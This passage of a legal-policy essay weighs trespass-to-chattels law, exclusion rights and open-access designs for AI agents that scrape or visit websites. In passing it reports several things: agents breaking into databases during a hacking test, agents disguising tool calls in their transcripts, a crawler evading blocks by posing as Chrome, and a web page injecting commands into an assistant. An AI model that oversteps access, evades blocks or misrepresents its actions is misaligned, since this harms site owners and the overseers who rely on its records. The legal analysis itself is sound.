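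Damage is again the obstacle, because negligence requires actual harm even in states that allow suits over harmless meddling with a chattel. Courts also usually refuse compensation for purely financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the Supreme Court of California denied recovery to businesses that lost customers when a leak drove residents away but suffered no injury or property damage. A company that paid investigators after an intrusion that damaged nothing could also be denied recovery. An owner whose files the agents corrupted would have a better claim.

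Employers, by contrast, are responsible for torts that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if they supervised those employees carefully. If judges applied this rule to agents by analogy, they could look for intent in the agents' recorded reasoning, and the developer could not use good safeguards as a defence. The developer would argue that the agents had acted outside their job, since cheating defeats the purpose of a test. Under the third Restatement of Agency, conduct falls outside the job when the employee does not intend it to serve the employer at all. California courts ask more broadly whether the wrong was a foreseeable outgrowth of the work, and a break-in during a test of hacking ability seems foreseeable in that sense.

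No court could apply the rule directly, because it makes an employer liable for a person's tort, and a program is not a person. But the common law has imposed liability without human intent before. Farmers whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's land traditionally pay for the damage without proof of carelessness, and the animal's intent is irrelevant.

Employer-style liability would also make agents' records central evidence, and those records may be unreliable. In about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, METR found that agents had made some tool calls look like different commands, always on a small scale. A developer might keep fewer records if plaintiffs could use them to prove its intent, which would make break-ins harder to investigate. Because the claim would still be for trespass to chattels, an owner in California would have to prove harm to the machine even after attributing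 every action to the developer.

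## Exclusion rights or open access: which better serves safe agent ecosystems

If California dropped the harm requirement, a company like Hugging Face could sue more easily over agents that read its databases without disrupting its servers. Amazon could use the same change to keep out a shopping assistant that its customers like. Legal scholars have debated such a strong right to exclude since the late 1990s, mostly with spam, search engines and price-comparison sites in mind. Agents strengthen both sides of the argument because they can do more damage than crawlers and can also do more for the people who send them.

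A rule about access to servers helps to make an agent ecosystem safe if, under it:

- site owners can tell which agent is visiting and who operates it;
- somebody can stop a harmful agent quickly;
- an identifiable person or company answers for the damage an agent does;
- servers, including small ones, survive the load;
- users can choose their own agents;
- researchers, journalists and competitors can still collect public information.

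The last two aims are partly about competition, but they also matter for safety. Researchers at Brave, a rival of Perplexity, found the flaw that let a web page issue commands to Comet. If each platform admitted only its own agent, fewer outsiders could test the agents people depend on.

### Property rules and liability rules

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) separates two decisions the law makes when interests conflict, as when one neighbour likes noise and the other wants silence. The law first decides who should prevail, then how to protect the winner. Under a property rule, anyone who wants what the winner has must buy it at a price the winner accepts. Under a liability rule, others may take or destroy it without asking, as long as they pay a value that a court or other public body sets. A house usually has both kinds of protection, since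 a neighbour must persuade the owner to sell, but the government can take it for a road and pay compensation.

Judge Whyte gave eBay a property rule, because Bidder's Edge had to stop crawling or accept eBay's terms. Letting the crawling continue and ordering Bidder's Edge to pay a set sum per request would have been a liability rule. Under *Hamidi*, by contrast, a visitor who does no harm owes nothing. Calabresi and Melamed point out that if the victim of a car accident can't sue, the law has chosen to give the driver an entitlement to be free of liability. Hamidi had the same entitlement, though Intel could still try to block him. Whoever had the better engineers would win, which is close to the "might makes right" that Calabresi and Melamed thought the law should replace.

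Law and economics scholars have generally preferred property rules where bargaining is cheap and liability rules where it is expensive. A crawler that fetches each of a small site's 2,000 pages once a month makes 24,000 requests a year. If each request costs the site's owner a thousandth of a cent and is worth a hundredth of a cent to the crawler's operator, the year's requests cost the owner 24 cents and are worth $2.40 to the operator. Both sides could gain from a licence, but the $2.16 difference would not cover a lawyer's fee for negotiating one.

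Bargaining is much cheaper, relative to the stakes, between two large companies. They may still not agree, because an owner can value keeping a rival out more than the rival would pay to get in. Amazon may be such an owner, given what it earns from advertisements that agents don't look at. A liability rule would let the agents in anyway in return for compensation, but somebody would have to decide how much to award for unseen advertisements.

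### The case for letting owners refuse

Most scholars of law and economics came to favour liability rules, yet courts mostly enforce property rules. In *Property and Property Rules* (2004), the law professor Henry Smith argued that the courts have good reason. In one of his examples, *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes* (1997), a company moved a trailer home across a couple's land after they had refused every offer. The crossing did no real damage to the land, but the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld $100,000 in punitive damages.

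Smith's explanation is based on information costs. A judge who knew that an asset was worth $100 with a probability of 75 percent and $40 otherwise could award the average value, $85, and be right on average over many cases, but judges often don't know the probabilities or even the possible outcomes. A right to exclude avoids this calculation because the owner decides what the asset is worth and how to use it. Outsiders need to know only where the boundary is, which Smith calls an on/off signal. He adds that exclusion leaves takers less room for opportunism and gives owners less reason to spend money defending themselves. A scraper that owed only court-set damages, for instance, could concentrate on the sites whose losses courts underestimate.

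Valuation would have been hard in X Corp.'s case, for instance, because nobody had separated Bright Data's share of the cost from other scrapers'.

The on/off signal is harder to apply to a public website. A fence keeps out all strangers alike, whereas a site's owner may admit readers and Google's crawler, refuse OpenAI's, and allow reading but not copying. Smith (2002), in *Exclusion versus Governance*, called such rules about particular visitors and uses governance and placed them at the opposite pole from exclusion. Many sites also give conflicting signals, with terms that ban scraping and a robots.txt file that doesn't. Smith's theory therefore strongly supports a right to refuse entry to private areas, such as the databases OpenAI's agents entered, but gives weaker support on public pages. Signed requests could narrow the gap, because a server can answer each one with a machine-readable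 refusal.

Atkinson wants the right to cover public sites as well, provided the owner has put up a real technical barrier. He compares a website to a backpack full of sweets, whose owner can let friends help themselves and still refuse a stranger. He is answering Orin Kerr, a law professor who argued in 2016 that publishing on the web means publishing to everyone, and that a visitor trespasses only by getting past something like a login. Atkinson replies that Kerr was writing about crime, where the standard should be higher, and that owners may refuse visitors before they enter as well as expel them afterwards. He seems right that showing something to most people does not oblige an owner to show it to everyone. But the stranger can see that the backpack's owner has refused, while a visitor to a website often learns of the objection only from a failed request, which could have other causes.

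He also warns that owners who can't exclude scrapers will put their pages behind logins, where the CFAA protects them, and everyone will lose access. LinkedIn made much the same argument in *hiQ*, and the ruling gives owners this incentive.

To protect useful scraping, Atkinson would make exceptions for academic research, journalism, public health and government transparency. The scraper would have to prove that it qualified, and a judge would weigh its purpose, the harm to the site and whether it could have obtained the data less intrusively. These exceptions partly address the objection that exclusion would shut out researchers, but they lose the simplicity that Smith values. A graduate student would also have to be ready to defend a lawsuit before finding out whether the exception applied.

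Another objection is that only the richest AI companies could afford access. Atkinson replies that society doesn't give away other goods because some buyers are poor, and that governments could offer grants. That is a fair answer when a newspaper that pays its reporters charges for access, but it is less satisfying when a platform charges for its users' posts and a rival to the largest AI companies can't pay.

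### Privacy and the owner's interests

Scraping can also harm the people whose information is on a site. In *The Great Scrape* (2025), Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog doubt that property is the right way to protect them. Their reason, which Atkinson quotes, is that many people can have the same personal data at once, so copying it deprives nobody of the original. Solove, whose recommendations Atkinson borrows for his exceptions, would treat scraping personal data as a conditional privilege. A scraper would have to show a specific and compelling public interest, beyond a vague promise to keep people safe, and the public would have to get something in return.

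A site owner's right to exclude protects users only as long as the owner chooses to enforce it. Atkinson hopes that websites will compete to protect their users from scrapers, but Techdirt reports that Reddit licensed its users' posts to Google for $60 million, and Judge Alsup thought X Corp. was content to let others copy posts for a fee. A privacy statute could bind both the platform and the scraper, which a trespass claim can't do because the platform decides whether to bring it.

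Open access also carries privacy risks. The *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the Knight Institute joined in support of Perplexity, describes a project that scraped public Venmo payments to show how much they revealed about users' daily lives. The project exposed a bad default setting, but a stalker could have run the same program.

### The case for open access

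Madisonian's blog post *Against Cyberproperty* (2008) rejects the comparison between networks and ordinary chattels because networks "only function through contact with other machines". It draws on Dan Burk, one of the earliest critics of the server cases. According to Lemley's *Place and Cyberspace* (2002), Burk objected that judges called the tort trespass to chattels but applied the stricter rules for land.

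Lemley adds that nobody enters a website. The visitor sends a request, and the owner's server sends back a page. This is technically accurate, and it explains why a plain request to an open server is so hard to call an intrusion. The argument is weaker when the visitor lies. If someone puts a fake coin in a vending machine, the machine releases the can, but its owner has not agreed to the sale. Similarly, when a scraper poses as an ordinary browser after the owner has blocked it, the server's response doesn't show that the owner consented.

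Lemley also argues that even if a website were a place, that alone would not justify giving its owner total control. Roads and parks are places too, and markets depend on them. He asks readers to imagine paying a different toll every time they turned a corner. If Sotheby's threw him out of its auction house, he could still stand in the street and see who left with a Picasso, but eBay has no public space outside it where he could do the same. An order to stay off eBay therefore excludes people more completely than an order to leave a building.

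Lemley also pointed to the law of nuisance, which deals with noise, smoke and similar disturbances between neighbours. Judges weigh the harm against the benefit of the activity, and sometimes let it continue if the neighbour receives compensation. He admits that this is slower than a flat ban. This approach might suit crawlers because the harm they cause varies in severity.

In 2002 Lemley thought the danger of visitors using up a server's capacity seemed remote, with good reason, since Bidder's Edge accounted for less than two percent of eBay's traffic. That part of his argument is weaker now that bots have knocked library and museum servers offline. Copying data still doesn't use it up, but it can use up the capacity of the server that provides it.

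### Too many vetoes

Dan Hunter, whose article Lemley was answering, feared that property rights in websites would produce an anticommons, where people use a resource too little because many owners can each veto its use. This is the reverse of a commons, such as an unfenced pasture, which people overuse because it is open to everyone. Lemley applied the idea to a search engine, which needs pages from tens of millions of owners and cannot get all their permissions in one place.

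How much exclusion rights hinder an agent depends on its task. Suppose an agent booking a trip needs access to an airline, a hotel, a railway, a calendar service and a payment service. If each has an independent 90 percent chance of admitting it, the agent can finish the job 59 percent of the time. With ten services, the figure falls to 35 percent. A search engine is less vulnerable because it can leave out a site that refuses and still be useful. Robots.txt has given site owners a kind of veto since 1994, and search engines have still prospered, largely because they crawl any site that doesn't refuse.

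Hunter's warning therefore applies most strongly to a rule that requires permission in advance, and less to one that only makes courts enforce an express refusal, which is what Intel and Amazon asked for. But default settings can refuse access on behalf of owners who never made a choice. Atkinson reports that more than a million Cloudflare customers chose to block AI crawlers, and that since July 2025 the company has blocked unauthorised ones by default on new domains. One company's default could thus create millions of vetoes. It could also make bargaining easier, since a crawler's operator could reach many owners through a single intermediary.

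### Platforms, rivals and researchers

The briefs filed in Amazon's case against Perplexity concern a few powerful vetoes, whereas Hunter worried about too many small ones. EFF objected to giving companies like Amazon "veto power" over how the public uses information on their sites, and argued that these companies were limiting AI tools that might not serve their business interests. Amazon fits this description because it blocks agents that compete with its own assistant.

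Atkinson answers that monopoly is a problem for antitrust law. This answer is weakened because antitrust law seldom requires companies to deal with their rivals, as the US Supreme Court made clear in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). Bright Data's counterclaims survived a motion to dismiss because X Corp. had allegedly tried to control where its customers bought data. A platform that only closed its own site to a rival's agent would be much harder to sue under antitrust law.

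The ACLU brief defends outside scrutiny, citing an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica which showed that advertisers on Facebook could exclude particular ethnic groups. The federal housing department later sued Facebook. Scraping has also helped researchers study online discrimination and election misinformation. The brief argues that automated tools mostly do what a person could do by hand, only faster, much as a tape recorder replaces written notes. This argument supports a researcher who collects a few thousand advertisements, but an AI company fetching millions of pages could also use it, even though requests at that speed may make the server fail. The Knight Institute has proposed a narrower solution, asking Congress for a safe harbour, or protection from liability, for research that serves the public interest and protects privacy.

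EFF and its allies trust technical defences more than lawsuits. In an older analysis of trespass claims, EFF preferred passwords and filters partly because they generally couldn't single out visitors for what they said or for being competitors. Filters can now make such distinctions. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse while leaving its store open to human shoppers, and agents that sign their requests are easy to identify by name.

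Techdirt similarly argues that an open web must let people write programs for it, and that technical remedies often exist when those programs become abusive. It concedes that concern about the burden on websites is reasonable. But a library whose server fails once a day may have no engineer to apply those remedies.

### The power to repel attacks

Eric Goldman accepts much of both arguments in his comment on McCarthy's account of the Perplexity ruling. He writes that server operators need the legal power to fend off hostile attacks, but that they "will overclaim any legally backed prerogative they have".

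The cases support him on both points. Hugging Face and CompuServe needed protection, but Intel used the tort against a critic, and eBay and LinkedIn had commercial reasons for shutting visitors out.

Goldman also worries that if sites put up more barriers by contract, ordinary users could unknowingly incur serious liability unless they checked the terms of every service they visited. But he asks why the law should not support Amazon when it has made its wishes so clear. He offers no solution and expects only difficult trade-offs.

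One answer is to make the strength of the right depend on the owner's reason for using it. Courts would give quick and certain help to an owner fending off an intruder or an overload, and less to one keeping out a competitor. Owners would describe every competitor as a security risk, as Amazon arguably did in part, but judges can test such claims. The Ninth Circuit examined Amazon's evidence on security and found it limited.

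### Disguise or accountability

Supporters of strong exclusion expect it to make operators accountable, because an agent that sneaks in faces an injunction. Critics expect it to reward disguise, because an agent that gives its name gets blocked. A simple model shows when each is right. Let V be the value to an operator of getting into a site, and a the share of sites that admit agents which sign their requests. Let d be the probability that a site detects and traces a disguised agent, and P the penalty the operator then suffers on top of losing access. If a disguised agent gets in wherever nobody detects it, signing pays when

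aV > (1 − d)V − dP, which is the same as d > (1 − a)V / (V + P).

| Share of sites that admit signed agents | Penalty for a disguised agent | Signing pays if sites detect more than |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 80% of disguised agents |
| 20% | Equal to the value of entry | 40% |
| 20% | Nine times the value of entry | 8% |
| 90% | None | 10% |
| 90% | Equal to the value of entry | 5% |

Under *Hamidi*, an agent that does no harm faces no penalty in trespass, so the rows with no penalty come closest to California law on public pages. A right to exclude without proof of harm would add a penalty, which would encourage agents to sign. It would probably also lead more sites to refuse agents, because a refusal is worth more when a court will enforce it. In the model, raising the share of sites that admit signed agents from 20 to 90 percent does as much good as a penalty of seven times the value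 of entry.

The model leaves out reputation, which matters. Atkinson recounts that Cloudflare accused Perplexity in August 2025 of changing its crawler's label and network when sites blocked it, and of sometimes posing as Chrome. OpenAI faced the same law, but Cloudflare found that its crawlers identified themselves and did not appear to evade blocks.

Some sites can also detect AI agents more easily than others. Amazon soon noticed Comet's assistant, but a small library may be unable to tell which bots are visiting it. Strong exclusion rights would therefore tend to encourage agents to identify themselves to Amazon but disguise themselves on small sites, which have more trouble coping with unwanted traffic.

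### Four designs compared

Lawmakers and judges could combine these ideas in many ways. Four designs cover most of the range.

- **Exclusion without proof of harm.** Once an owner has clearly refused a visitor, a court will order the visitor to stay out. Epstein's proposal in *Hamidi* was a version of this, and *Register.com* came close to it.
- **The harm-based tort.** An owner can block anyone but can sue only over impairment, loss of use or another listed harm. This is California's rule.
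- **Open access with duties.** Automated visitors may fetch public pages if they identify themselves and respect published limits on load. An owner may block a visitor that breaks these duties or poses a security risk, and may sue over a breach without proving that a server slowed down.
- **Compulsory paid access.** An owner has to admit automated visitors that pay a price set by a public body.

The table gives a rough judgement of how each would perform.

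| Aim | Exclusion without proof of harm | Harm-based tort | Open access with duties | Compulsory paid access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners can identify agents | Mixed | Weak | Strong, if enforced | Fairly strong |
| Somebody can stop harmful agents | Strong against known operators | Often only after harm | Strong, if owners can block | Weak without a security exception |
| Someone answers for damage | Easier to sue, intent still needed | Harm and intent both needed | Clearer, since operators are named | Clear for operators that pay |
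| Servers survive the load | Large sites gain most | Weak against many small loads | Strong, if limits respond to traffic | Depends on the price |
| Users choose their agents | Weak | Fairly strong, but open to contract claims | Strong | Strong, at a price |
| Researchers and rivals keep access | Weak without exceptions | Fairly strong, but open to contract claims | Strong | Weak for those who can't pay |

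A right to exclude without proof of harm would let an owner act before a server failed. It would also cover an intruder who read medical records without changing anything, which the harm-based tort does not cover. But an owner like Hugging Face would still have to prove that OpenAI intended the contact.

Dropping the harm requirement would help small sites less than they might expect. Nearly all the owners in the leading server cases were substantial companies. Even without that requirement, a library that rents its server may lack the possession needed to sue, may not know whom to sue, and can rarely afford a lawsuit.

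The harm-based tort serves users' choice well, because a site owner has no claim against an assistant that loads a few pages. But an open-access rule that leaves contracts enforceable gives little protection to anyone who has accepted a site's terms. hiQ, for example, won its argument about public pages under the CFAA but then lost its business because of a user agreement.

Trespass to chattels is weakest against the combined load of many crawlers, because each operator can argue that its own requests did no harm. Calabresi and Melamed suggested that, when it is unclear whether a benefit is worth its cost, the law should generally put the cost on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. For crawling, that will usually be the operator, which can store copies, spread out its requests and stop its own teams from collecting the same data twice. Otherwise, thousands of small sites would each have to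 buy more capacity.

**Open access with duties** follows that suggestion most directly. The duties can also be easy to check. If the law required visitors to obey a server's "Retry-After" instruction, the owner could prove a breach from its own logs without working out which of twenty operators had caused the slowdown. In the earlier illustration, 22 operators overwhelm a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second. If they comply with an instruction to halve their rates, the total falls from 1,008 to 854 requests a second and the average response takes about 7 milliseconds.

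An owner could set the limit at zero and call it load management, so the law would have to require limits that bear some relation to capacity and treat similar visitors alike. An owner who gave Google's crawler a hundred requests a second would then need a reason to give a rival search engine none. Judges would have to settle disputes over these limits, which would involve some of the expense that Smith's simple boundary avoids.

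A harder objection is that dishonest operators will ignore the duties. They would also ignore a right to exclude, but the model suggests that admitting honest agents makes signing more attractive. To protect small sites, a statute could set a fixed sum for each breach and let a public authority collect it, so that a library, for example, would have some chance of a remedy without hiring a lawyer.

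The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity concerns customers' accounts, so arguments about public pages do not settle it. The European Union regulates a similar situation in banking. Its second Payment Services Directive (2015) requires banks to give licensed companies access to a customer's payment account if the customer consents. These companies must identify themselves to the bank and carry insurance or a comparable guarantee. The bank can refuse them access if it has objective, documented grounds to suspect fraud or unauthorised access.

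Under similar rules, a shopping agent would have to identify itself, and Amazon would have to produce evidence of a danger before blocking it. The banking scheme took years of detailed regulation, though, and banks already had supervisors to enforce it. Online shops have no comparable supervisor, and the cost of a licence could keep out the small developers whom open access should help.

Compulsory paid access is a liability rule with some precedent in copyright law. Lemley notes that the US copyright statute contains several compulsory licences, which let people use certain works for a set fee without the owner's permission. Cloudflare's service for charging crawlers, by contrast, is a property rule, because the owner can still refuse access.

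The price would be hard to set for the reasons Smith gives, since fetches differ widely in how much they cost the site and how many answers they supply. A price based on the server's costs would earn a newspaper very little, while one based on the value of its articles would amount to a copyright royalty. Reddit and X Corp. would also collect fees for posts their users own.

Payment does not remedy every harm. A site should not have to admit an agent that leaks customers' passwords just because the agent's operator has paid, and Atkinson points out that a fee is useless to an owner who wants to protect personal information. Compulsory access might still make sense for bulk data held by a few dominant platforms, where the buyers are known and the platforms already sell access on their own terms.

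These aims call for different rules for private areas and public pages. Behind a password, the boundary is clear to every visitor, the harm often comes from what an intruder reads, and the reasons for requiring proof of damage to the machine are weak. A customer's own agent is the difficult exception, and the banking rules suggest one way to handle it. On public pages, open access with duties seems to work best because it gives honest agents a reason to identify themselves and small sites a breach they can prove.

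Only a legislature could enact this whole arrangement, and the majority in *Hamidi* thought new property rights on the internet were a matter for legislators. Judges could still adopt parts of it without a statute. They could treat an operator's failure to obey a server's request to slow down as strong evidence that the operator lacked consent and knew it was adding to the harm. In an injunction, they could cap an agent's requests and require it to identify itself, as Whyte could have done with Bidder's Edge, and reserve a total ban for operators that disobey.
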